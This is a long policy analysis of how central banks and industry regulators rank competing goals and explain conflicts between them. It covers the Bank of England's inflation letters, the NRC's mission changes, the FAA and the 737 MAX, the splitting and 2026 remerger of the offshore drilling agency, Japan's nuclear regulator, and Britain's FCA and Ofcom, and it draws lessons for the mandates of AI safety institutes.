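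The Treasury also warned that changing the law could make later changes easier. A priority set in statute may last only as long as the majority that supports it. In August 2026, less than three years after the change, Labour promised to restore the employment goal, and the leader of New Zealand First, a smaller party, also favoured restoring it. Economists quoted in BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial* thought it would make little difference. The November election was so close that, according to interest.co.nz's *Final election results*, the right needed the small Opportunity party to form a government, so the mandate may well change again. Aziz and Smith, in *Monetary policy objectives*, describe a longer history in which the aims of monetary policy varied with the pressing social issues of the day.

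One part of New Zealand's law does make political interference easier to see. Ministers can override the bank's goals by issuing a formal order, which expires within a year. The Treasury advised against using this power in 2023 because it would draw the markets' attention to the limits of the bank's independence. The prospect of such attention is a useful deterrent. If the law required a similar dated public order for an AI institute, a minister would find it harder to quietly make the institute put a trade deal ahead of safety.

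### Letters from the Bank of England

A priority has little force if nothing happens when a bank fails to meet it. Britain ranks the Bank of England's goals and also requires the Bank to explain conflicts between them. Since 1997 the governor has had to write an open letter to the Chancellor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. In the letter, the governor must explain why inflation has moved away from the target, what the Bank is doing about it, how long inflation will take to return, and any trade-off the Bank has made between inflation and output.

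A separate statistics office measures inflation, and its figure alone triggers the letter, so the governor can't avoid writing by judging the Bank's performance generously. Mervyn King wrote the first one in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1%.

Andrew Bailey, the governor during the later surge, wrote a letter in September 2021 and then about every three months while inflation stayed above 3%. In autumn 2021 the Bank expected inflation to rise slightly above 4% and then fall back, but it reached 11.1% a year later. In each letter Bailey put an explanation and a forecast on the record, which made this error easy to document.

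The letters had few direct consequences. Bailey kept his job, no government dismissed a member of the rate-setting committee, and successive Chancellors confirmed the 2% target. The Bank raised its rate from 0.1% to 5.25% between December 2021 and August 2023, but the Federal Reserve and the ECB, which did not have to write letters, also raised theirs sharply.

There were milder consequences. Members of Parliament questioned Bailey repeatedly. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and in April 2024 he recommended changes, including replacing outdated software. A House of Lords committee also examined the Bank's independence and called for stronger parliamentary oversight. Inflation of 11% would probably have prompted such inquiries even without the letters, which mainly served to organise the explanation. This still counts as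 accountability by Bovens's definition, which includes public embarrassment among the possible consequences.

New Zealand began with a tougher rule, a 1989 law that let the government dismiss the governor for missing the agreed target. Inflation rose above the 0–2% target range in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, stayed in office. Ball and Sheridan note that the range widened to 0–3% in 1997. The Labour government gave Adrian Orr a second term as governor in November 2022, when inflation was 7.2%. Governments seem reluctant to punish a central bank for missing its target, perhaps because they can seldom tell whether the cause was poor judgement or bad luck.

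### What AI oversight bodies lack

Central banks have one agreed measure of their main goal. People argue about how to calculate a price index, but most accept the official figure. No comparable figure exists for the risk that an AI institute has prevented.

How easily a goal can be measured can also affect its rank. One reason New Zealand's Reserve Bank gave for ranking price stability above employment was that inflation is easier to measure, so emphasising it reduces errors. A government that applied this reasoning to AI might wrongly put innovation ahead of safety, because launch dates, investment and sales are much easier to measure than disasters that did not happen. An AI body that puts safety first has to accept weaker evidence about its top goal than a central bank has about inflation.

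Inflation data also arrive often. A central bank with monthly figures gets 120 readings in ten years, which outsiders can use to compare its record with its promises. An AI institute may test only a few major models in a year, and each test may use new methods because the models have changed. Critics will therefore have trouble telling whether the institute's priorities have changed or only the systems it tests.

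Changes in interest rates usually take one to two years to have their full effect on inflation. Despite this fairly short delay, New Zealand was still arguing in 2026 about decisions from 2020. The harm from a decision to clear an AI model could appear within days if criminals misuse the model, or only years later if a weakness spreads through other systems. For the rarest dangers, the institute cannot wait for results, because a single failure could be catastrophic. Its overseers have to judge each decision by what staff knew at the time.

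Legal independence makes it easier for a bank to follow its stated priority when doing so is unpopular. The EU treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from governments, and amending the treaties requires every member state to agree. The British AI institute and the American centre have no such protection, so copying the ECB's wording into either mandate would leave ministers just as free to change their minds.

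Central banks are also a poor test of resistance to capture by industry. The main outside pressure on interest rates comes from governments that want cheap borrowing before an election, and legislators made the banks independent mostly to resist that pressure. Commercial banks have a stake in monetary policy too, but no single company gains as much from one interest-rate decision as an AI developer could gain from one favourable test report.

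The automatic letter is easier to copy than the inflation target. A law could require an AI institute to write to Parliament within 30 days whenever a developer releases a model without fixing a severe flaw the institute has found. The letter would explain when the institute found the flaw, whom it warned and why it did or did not publish, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. The institute could avoid writing by classifying the flaw as less than severe, a loophole the Bank of England does not have. A separate body would therefore have to decide which findings count as severe, using criteria set before the tests.

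## Regulators that promoted the industry they policed

Four older regulators had to keep an industry safe while they, or the ministry above them, also promoted it. After each lost the public's confidence, the government changed its structure or mandate. Only the reform of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied mainly on stating which goal came first. The other three reforms separated promotion from regulation, although two of those agencies already worked under laws that put safety ahead of growth.

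### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private American companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission both their sponsor and their regulator. It directed the commission to encourage the industry "to the maximum extent consistent with" national security and public health and safety. Read literally, this makes promotion a secondary goal. But the act left the commission to decide how much safety was enough, so the officials who wanted reactors built also set the safety standard for them.

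A series of challenges, rather than a single accident, brought the commission down. Carrigan describes growing allegations in the 1960s and early 1970s that its rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had not properly applied a new environmental law to its licences. At hearings that began the next year, some of the government's own reactor experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work.

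Congress split the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the promotional philosophy of earlier years still influenced the NRC's work. Many of the NRC's staff had come from its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, and brought that agency's rules and habits with them.

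The NRC tightened its requirements after the accident, but it still considered companies' costs. In late 2001 it let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection. Workers later found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. By then the NRC had had no duty to promote nuclear power for more than 25 years.

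### A new mission for the nuclear regulator

By the 2020s, politicians of both parties complained that the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the agency to rewrite its mission statement. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, the new statement had to say that regulation would be efficient and would "not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits, while staying consistent with the laws of 1954 and 1974.

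The commissioners disagreed about how much the act changed the agency's role. Hanson (2025), in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, argued that it left the agency's safety mandate and non-promotional role untouched. Hanson reasoned that an early draft of the bill would have amended the 1974 law, but Congress chose to change only the mission statement, and that the word "unnecessarily" implied some limits were necessary. Hanson also objected to promising regulation "for the benefit of society and the environment", because the law lets the NRC consider only public health and safety when it decides whether a reactor is safe enough.

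The commission adopted that phrase anyway, in a text that two of Hanson's colleagues had proposed. When the NRC (2025) published it, the new chairman, David Wright, said that Congress wanted the agency to be "an enabler" of nuclear technology. Four months later President Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which went further. With the previous mission statement, as World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* quotes it, the texts run as follows:

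| Text | Safety | Growth of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement before 2025 | "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" | Not mentioned |
| ADVANCE Act, July 2024 | The same standard | Regulation must "not unnecessarily limit" it |
| Mission statement, January 2025 | "protects public health and safety" | By "enabling" safe and secure use |
| Executive order, May 2025 | "while ensuring reactor safety" | "facilitating nuclear power" |

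In the last row, facilitation has become the main verb, and safety is a condition on it. As in the EU's AI Act, it is unclear whether "while ensuring" sets a minimum requirement. The order also requires the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's reading of the law. Agencies must follow the law when they carry out the order, according to its own terms, so a court might have to settle the question.

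The case for the order is that a regulator with safety as its only goal will be too cautious. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later finished. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. But the number of new reactors is a poor measure of a regulator's caution. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, blames the shortage of new reactors on cheap natural gas and a lack of finance.

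The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and enforced the deadline by capping the fees the agency could charge. It also required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules. By September 2026, the revision covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both senior Democrats (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

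A change proposed by the NRC closely resembles a choice between forms of priority statement. For 50 years the NRC has combined a maximum radiation dose with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below it. In July 2026 it proposed to drop the duty (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The annual limit for a worker is 50 millisieverts. If workers at a plant receive 10 and a cheap shield would reduce this to 8, the duty requires the shield, but a limit alone does not. The proposal falls between these two rules because it would require stricter protection as doses approached the limit.

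Ho Nieh, who became chairman in January 2026, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the standards for exposure would not change. He is right that a number is easier to apply than the word "reasonably". But Murray and Kaptur point out that the proposal would also let some workers' doses be averaged over several years and let companies request higher public limits in certain situations. These changes could make the new rule less protective than the old one, even though it is clearer.

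The 1974 separation has also weakened. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets an applicant cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the War Department as evidence that a reactor's safety features work. The applicant must still show that any changes to the design or site meet the NRC's requirements. The regulator may save time by not repeating good tests, but it now relies partly on the safety judgement of the department that promotes the technology. In November the agency also narrowed the role of its independent committee of reactor experts to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

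Camacho reports that Energy Department officials sit on a steering board for the reforms and that the White House must clear the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them. Three unnamed officials said the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. Trump dismissed Hanson in June 2025. Three months earlier, Hanson had defended the agency's independence as a "purposeful lesson learned" from the Atomic Energy Commission (The Washington Times, 2025). Nieh rejects the charge of interference and told Congress the agency was not under attack (Portuondo, 2026).

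The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. *Nuclear Power*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, attributes most of the loss to voluntary retirements. The loss still leaves fewer people to rewrite the rules and review a growing number of applications.

These events are better evidence of political redirection than of capture. The president issued the main orders openly, and nuclear start-ups benefited from them, but that does not show that the companies caused them. The White House review has delayed some rules that industry wanted, including one for fusion power that the commissioners were ready to publish in May 2025. Congress never repealed the 1974 split, but presidential orders, appointments and reviews changed how it worked.

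### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA to regulate air commerce in the way that would best promote "its development and safety". It separately directed the agency to encourage civil aviation.

On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner, which crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. After an earlier cargo fire, accident investigators had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in holds of that type. The FAA had refused because it judged that the benefits would not justify the cost. The crash made that refusal an embarrassing example of weighing the industry's expenses against passengers' lives, and the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to change the agency's mandate.

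In October 1996, Congress made safety and security "the highest priorities in air commerce" and removed most of the language about promotion from the FAA's mandate, but it did not divide the agency. The change was smaller than its reputation suggests. The law still directs the FAA to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics", and the legislators who negotiated the final text explained that they did not mean to alter the agency's organisation or functions. They mainly wanted to correct a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety.

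The FAA still treated companies as clients after the wording changed. In 2003 it began a "customer service initiative" for the businesses it regulated. In 2008 Congress learned that FAA officials had let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft that were overdue for safety inspections.

The hardest test was the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated too steep a climb. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

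According to the House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model and would have owed Southwest $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make its MCAS software seem unimportant. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

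Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. The law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50. The committee found that Boeing's authorised employees several times knew of a problem and did not pass it on.

The Transportation Department's inspector general described the same weakness less dramatically in reports published in 2020 and 2021. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, then made it more powerful during development. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of the software until after the first crash. The inspector general also concluded that the delegation system did not make the authorised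 employees independent enough of their employer.

A ranking of priorities cannot guide officials who don't know that a conflict exists. If the engineers thought MCAS was a minor adjustment, they had no reason to weigh safety against Boeing's schedule. An AI institute that depends on a developer for access and for a description of the model could miss a conflict in the same way, even if its mandate firmly puts safety first.

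But the FAA made some decisions knowing the risks. Its specialists warned that debris from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, and managers overruled them after Boeing argued that a redesign was impractical. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the software, if not corrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying because it had told pilots how to respond and expected Boeing to fix the software within months. In effect, the FAA treated safety as a minimum standard and judged that a few months of extra risk would still meet it. If it had ranked safety strictly above its other goals, it would have grounded the fleet.

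Congress was also inconsistent. In October 2018, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers. The "highest priority" language stayed in the statute, while newer provisions pressed the agency to certify aircraft faster.

The response to the crashes changed how the FAA oversaw manufacturers but not how it ranked its priorities. A December 2020 law required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, gave the FAA control over which company employees could act on its behalf, and banned companies from pressuring those employees. Oversight problems continued. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and US accident investigators later found that Boeing's poor supervision of its factory was the main cause and that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

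The 1996 amendment may still have helped. US airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. But safety had begun improving before 1996, and it improved similarly in other rich countries, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the new wording caused. The investigations also don't show how often FAA engineers cited the safety mandate and won.

### The Minerals Management Service

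American law on offshore drilling has long contained something like a ranking of goals. Under a 1978 amendment, the government should make the seabed available for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". In 1982 the interior secretary, James Watt, created the Minerals Management Service to carry out this policy. One of its divisions leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their safety, and another collected the government's share of the revenue.

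On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had leased, killed 11 workers and released several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the Minerals Management Service because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another enforced safety and environmental rules, and a separate office collected revenue.

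The usual explanation for the agency's failure is its structure. More drilling meant more revenue, and strict regulation could slow drilling. The agency could also fund a substantial part of its budget from lease income, which gave it a financial stake in production. Evidence of misconduct made this explanation more convincing. Inspectors general had found that employees accepted meals, trips and tickets from oil companies, and that a few did much worse. One official admitted that many inspectors at a Louisiana office had grown up with the people they inspected and had once worked on the same platforms.

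Carrigan accepts that conflicting goals played some part but argues that this account puts too much weight on revenue. The agency had kept its revenue and offshore staff in separate divisions from the start to limit the conflict. Its most notorious scandal involved a programme in the revenue division that sold oil the government had received instead of cash, and the programme's staff did not oversee drilling safety. For most of the agency's history, its worst problems were failures to collect money, which Carrigan traces to poor coordination between the two divisions.

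The agency's origins support the point about coordination, because Watt combined revenue collection, drilling regulation and leasing to solve a problem that separating them had created. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey regulated offshore drilling while a different bureau managed leasing, and the two worked together badly. The survey also collected revenue through 11 regional offices and lost several hundred million dollars a year, according to the commission whose report led Watt to act.

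Carrigan also argues that the agency favoured drilling partly because elected politicians and the public did. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book recounts that Congress nearly abolished the agency in the 1990s, and in 1995 passed a law that reduced royalties on deepwater oil. Delivering more leases and more money was then a good way for the agency to survive. In 2008 Congress let a long-standing ban on drilling off much of the coast expire. In 2009, for the first time in 25 years of Gallup polling on the question, more Americans gave priority to economic growth than to protecting the environment. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama proposed to open more of the seabed to drilling.

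If the agency was doing what Congress wanted, its lenience looks more like obedience than capture. But wanting more oil is different from wanting weak safety rules, and few voters would have chosen cheaper drilling if they had known it would bring a blowout. The law also still made development "subject to environmental safeguards". Political demand and the agency's structure are compatible explanations. Carrigan acknowledges that putting leasing and safety in one division made it easier for the agency to favour development when politicians and the public leaned that way.

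Dividing the agency did not quickly produce a good regulator. In 2016 Congress's audit office reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had failed to correct long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The following year the bureau's director, a Trump appointee, described its work as part of a drive for American "energy dominance", even though leasing was another bureau's job.

In July 2026 the government put the leasing and safety bureaus back together. The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the bureaus had much the same workforce and duplicated each other's managers and computer systems. It leaves every safety regulation in force, keeps revenue collection separate, and requires the director to report within a year on improvements to inspections. It also says the merger is expected to advance the administration's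 energy and minerals priorities.

According to the order, reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies, not the agency's structure. That is accurate but incomplete. The presidential commission on the spill blamed mistakes by BP and its contractors, but it also found that regulators had lacked the authority, money and technical skill to prevent them.

Carrigan's evidence suggests that the government kept the less important separation, the one between revenue collection and safety regulation. He found little sign that collecting revenue had weakened safety regulation, and more reason to worry about leasing and safety sharing a division, as they now do again. His findings on coordination lend some support to a merger, but less to cutting staff at the same time. The administration has proposed reducing the two bureaus' workforce by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency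 reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office.

Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that former investigators of the 2010 disaster fear for safety and environmental oversight. Many legislators paid little attention to the plan. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Rep. Huffman's office, 2026) reports that some seemed not to know about it when reporters asked in April. Secretaries of the interior had created, divided and reunited the agency by their own orders, without needing a vote in Congress.

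### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency

Japan created its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in 2001 to ensure safety, a mandate that contained no conflict on paper. But the agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry during their careers. An official who was strict with power companies might soon work for colleagues whose job was to help those companies.

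On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power.

The inquiry's evidence of capture goes beyond friendly relations. By 2006 both the safety agency and the company knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could knock out all its power, but the agency did not make the company act. The agency also failed to pass on measures that the United States had adopted after the attacks of September 2001, and these measures might have prevented the accident. In the 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission had told companies that they need not plan for a long power failure, and had asked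 them to draft the justification. This comes close to the proof that Carpenter and Moss demand, because it connects the companies' efforts to rules that left the public in danger.

The inquiry warned that changing names and replacing people would not be enough. The government first planned to move the agency to the Environment Ministry, which Carrigan compares with the American split of 1974, but Parliament chose a stronger design. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is administratively attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners exercise their powers independently. The law also restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, which addresses career incentives that restructuring alone would not.

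The authority has often disappointed the industry. It made operators meet new standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures before they could restart reactors. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath a reactor at Tsuruga. The old agency had never made a comparable decision. Public opposition and court orders also kept reactors closed, so the regulator's strictness only partly explains the low number of restarts.

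The authority's independence has limits. After the accident, Japan restricted reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20. A 2023 law moved this limit out of the authority's legislation and returned control over it to the economy ministry, which promotes nuclear power and can now approve longer operation for plants that spent years shut down. The authority kept the power to inspect old reactors and reject unsafe ones. Its commissioners accepted the change four to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified it and that it would not improve safety.

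### Rankings, splits and what they left alone

| Agency | Mandate before the reform | Main reform | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Promotion so far as consistent with safety | Split by statute in 1974 | Promotional attitudes in 1979; "facilitating" added by presidential order in 2025 |
| FAA | Development and safety together | Safety made the highest priority in 1996 | Managers overruled safety specialists on the 737 MAX |
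| Minerals Management Service | Development subject to safeguards | Divided by ministerial order in 2010–11 | Leasing and safety recombined in 2026 |
| Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Safety only, inside a promoting ministry | Independent authority from 2012 | Rejected a restart; lost the operating-life limit |

The FAA is the only direct test of a stated priority, and that test combined two changes, ranking safety first and dropping most of the agency's duty to promote aviation. The result is discouraging but not decisive. Investigators could judge the agency against the priority, but they did so after 346 people had died. Before that, nobody had to publish a reason when a manager overruled a specialist, so departures from the ranking stayed within the agency. If managers had been required to explain such decisions publicly, the dispute over the rudder cables might have come to light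 while the aircraft was still being designed.

The two mandates with conditional wording also show the risk of ranking goals vaguely. "Consistent with" safety and "subject to" safeguards both put protection ahead of growth, but officials who favoured growth could choose a low standard of protection and truthfully report that they had met it.

Splitting regulation from promotion also had a mixed record. Splits made by statute lasted longer, at least on paper, than those made by ministerial order. They worked best where they changed careers and powers as well as the organisation chart, as in Japan. But Japan's split also followed the most traumatic accident, and the memory of Fukushima may have made officials cautious whatever their mandate.

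### Agencies that nobody investigated

Cases like these are a biased sample, because inquiries seldom examine an agency until something goes wrong. Carrigan's statistical sample, for example, contained 38 regulators with another major task and 11 that only regulated. Suppose that every one of them had the same 8% chance of a disaster over some period. The expected numbers would be:

38 × 0.08 ≈ 3 disasters at agencies with another task

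11 × 0.08 ≈ 1 disaster at agencies that only regulated

Someone who collected the histories of these failures would find conflicting missions in three out of four cases, even if the second task made no difference. To learn whether a second task matters, a researcher must also count the agencies with two tasks that had no disaster. Carrigan's regressions make this kind of comparison for ordinary performance, but disasters are too rare for one.

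Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators search an agency's files for warnings and conflicts after an accident, and a large agency's files nearly always contain some. According to the Cato Institute's review, Obama and members of Congress had generally praised the agency whose design they condemned after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Splitting an agency also suits politicians because it is quick and visible, whether or not the agency's structure caused the accident.

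Disasters are rare, so reforms may look better than they are. Even if Japan's reactors had a one-in-30 chance of a serious accident each year, they would have a 62% chance of getting through the 14 years since 2012 without one. Such a record is therefore weak evidence that the new authority has reduced the danger.

Ordinary disputes would be more informative. A researcher could collect every case in which an FAA manager overruled a safety specialist and check whether, after 1996, managers did this less often when the manufacturer had a lot of money at stake. Near misses such as Davis-Besse would also help, because they are more common than disasters and show how a regulator behaved before it knew the outcome.

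## British regulators with secondary goals and duties to explain

British law states regulators' priorities in several ways. The financial regulators have primary and secondary goals, the communications regulator must explain some conflicts after settling them, and the water regulator has a long list of duties with little guidance on which comes first. Parliamentary committees regularly question these regulators. Their record, which consists mostly of ordinary decisions rather than disasters, suggests that each form of wording leaves officials more freedom than it first appears to.

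### A secondary goal for financial regulators

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* gives both regulators a secondary objective of facilitating the international competitiveness of the British economy, particularly its financial sector, and the economy's growth in the medium to long term.

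The law once required the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, to consider the desirability of keeping Britain competitive. Parliament dropped this requirement after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the authority described sustained political pressure to regulate with a "light touch" and to remember London's competitive position. It had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but its account suggests that a goal a regulator only has to consider can still influence it strongly when ministers care about that goal.

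The 2023 wording ranks the new growth goal second and limits it in two other ways. The regulators must advance it only "so far as reasonably possible" and "subject to aligning with relevant international standards". When the PRA pursues growth, it must act in a way that advances its primary goals, which are the soundness of firms and the protection of insurance policyholders. The PRA also has an older secondary goal, effective competition, and the Act does not rank one above the other.

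The FCA has more latitude, because the law requires it to advance at least one of three operational goals: protecting consumers, protecting the integrity of the financial system, and promoting competition in consumers' interests. Suppose it abolishes a warning that protects some borrowers, because the warning discourages new lenders from entering the market. The change helps growth and competition but weakens consumer protection. The FCA could defend it as compatible with its mandate, since competition is an operational goal, but a consumer group could fairly complain that the FCA had put growth ahead of protection.

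The FCA interpreted the new goal cautiously at first. In a 2023 statement quoted by Burges Salmon, a law firm, it said it did not have to "facilitate short-term economic growth" or expand the financial sector where that might harm the wider economy later. This interpretation reduces the conflict between growth and protection, but the FCA can revise it because it is the FCA's own.

The Act required each regulator to make two reports to the Treasury on how it had complied. The FCA completed this obligation in July 2025 with its second report, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report 2024/25* (2025). When they consult on a new rule, both regulators must also explain why it is compatible with their general duties. This is weaker than a duty to explain conflicts, because a regulator can argue that a rule is compatible with all its goals without saying which goal it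 compromised.

### The Lords inquiry into the growth goal

The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee began examining the new goal in May 2024 and published *Growing pains* (2025) thirteen months later. According to the law firm Linklaters, the committee concluded that pervasive risk aversion, regulatory uncertainty and inefficiency were hindering progress towards the goal.

UK Finance (2025), the banking industry's trade body, had made this case in recommendations it sent the committee after its chief executive, David Postings, gave evidence. It wanted the government to address overlaps between regulators, especially those involving the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints. It also asked for regular updates to the measures of success, with more attention to outcomes in the real economy, and for a "Competitiveness Champion" in government to assess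 independently how the regulators were carrying out the Act.

Consumer campaigners feared that the competitiveness goal would make regulators too lenient. In 2022, more than 50 economists had warned ministers against the goal because they thought concern for competitiveness had encouraged lax regulation before 2008.

The regulators faced pressure from both sides. In January 2025 Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, wrote to the prime minister that deeper reforms would require the government to accept greater risk and some failures. In effect, Rathi was asking ministers for a clearer priority. If ministers had published how many bad loans or failed firms they would tolerate, the FCA would have had something like a goal with a floor, and ministers would have been partly responsible for the failures.

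After the Treasury replied, the committee issued a formal response that welcomed the government's initial steps but challenged its reply, according to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth* (2025). Westminster Brief (2026) reproduces the March 2026 Lords debate on the report, in which the committee's new chair asked what the goal was actually achieving.

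### Whether growth stayed secondary

Several decisions suggest that regulators gave growth more weight even though its legal rank did not change. In July 2024 the FCA stopped requiring listed companies to get shareholder approval for most large deals. It said openly that the new rules allowed greater risk and that this better suited an economy in need of growth. In January 2025 the PRA postponed the last part of the Basel rules, an international agreement on bank capital, until 2027. It cited uncertainty about American plans, competitiveness and growth.

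The delay fits awkwardly with the 2023 wording, because the Basel rules are an international standard. But the PRA had estimated that the new rules would raise the main capital requirement by less than 1% on average, so a year's delay probably reduced safety only slightly. A strict ranking of the goals would have ruled out even that loss, but the Act does not specify how much harm to a primary goal is too much.

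Other decisions went against the industry. In October 2025 the FCA proposed that lenders compensate people who had taken out car loans without being told about certain commissions. It estimated that this would cost lenders about £11 billion. The Treasury had earlier tried to intervene in a related Supreme Court case because it feared for Britain's reputation as a place to do business, but the court refused. The proposal suggests that growth had not become the FCA's main goal.

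In 2024 the FCA proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating, which would have told the public more but could have damaged firms that turned out to be innocent. The industry, ministers and the Lords committee all objected, and the FCA dropped the plan in March 2025. Critics had reasonable arguments about fairness as well as competitiveness, so the growth goal was not necessarily the reason the FCA backed down.

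Together, the decisions are consistent with a goal that remained secondary but gained influence, in large part because of ministers. In November 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that regulation after the financial crisis had gone too far in trying to eliminate risk, and she sent the regulators new letters setting out the government's priorities. Both the capital delay and the compensation scheme would have been hard to predict from the Act alone.

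### Ofcom's duty to explain conflicts

Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting, post, radio frequencies and online safety. Section 3 of the *Communications Act 2003* requires it principally to further the interests of citizens in communications matters and the interests of consumers in the relevant markets. Citizens are all members of the public, while consumers are the people who use the services in those markets. Their interests can conflict. For example, if Ofcom moved frequencies from free television to mobile phones, consumers might get cheaper data while citizens lost a channel that everyone could watch.

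The section goes on to list seven things that Ofcom must secure and 15 considerations that it must take into account where relevant, including innovation, competition, the vulnerability of children and the prevention of crime. A further six apply to online safety. The Act provides different rules for different conflicts:

| Conflict | Which duty wins | What section 3 requires Ofcom to publish |
|---|---|---|
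| Universal postal service against a general duty | The postal service | Nothing specific |
| Citizens against consumers, in an important case | Whichever Ofcom thinks best | A statement, and a summary in the annual report |
| Other general duties, in an important case | Whichever Ofcom thinks best | A summary in the annual report |
| General duties, in any other case | Whichever Ofcom thinks best | Nothing |

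A case is important if it involves a major change in Ofcom's activities, is likely to have a significant impact on communications businesses or the public, or seems unusually important to Ofcom for another reason. The statement must describe the conflict, how Ofcom resolved it and why. Ofcom must publish it as soon as possible after the decision, but can wait while the law requires it to keep part of the statement confidential.

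These requirements specify precisely what a statement must contain, but much less precisely when Ofcom must write one. Ofcom judges for itself whether two duties conflict. If its staff believe that a decision serves citizens and consumers equally well, they have nothing to explain. In the *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 2025*, Ofcom's chair similarly presented economic growth as often serving the interests of citizens and consumers. A regulator that sincerely believes its goals support each other will report few conflicts between them. The Bank of England has no such discretion over when to write its inflation letters, because an outside statistic triggers them.

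It is unclear how often Ofcom has used the duty. The contents list of Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, has no heading for conflicts between duties. A summary could appear under another heading, or there may have been no important conflict to summarise that year. But a reader who wants to know which goals Ofcom overrode has no obvious place to look, and that weakens the duty even if Ofcom has complied with it fully.

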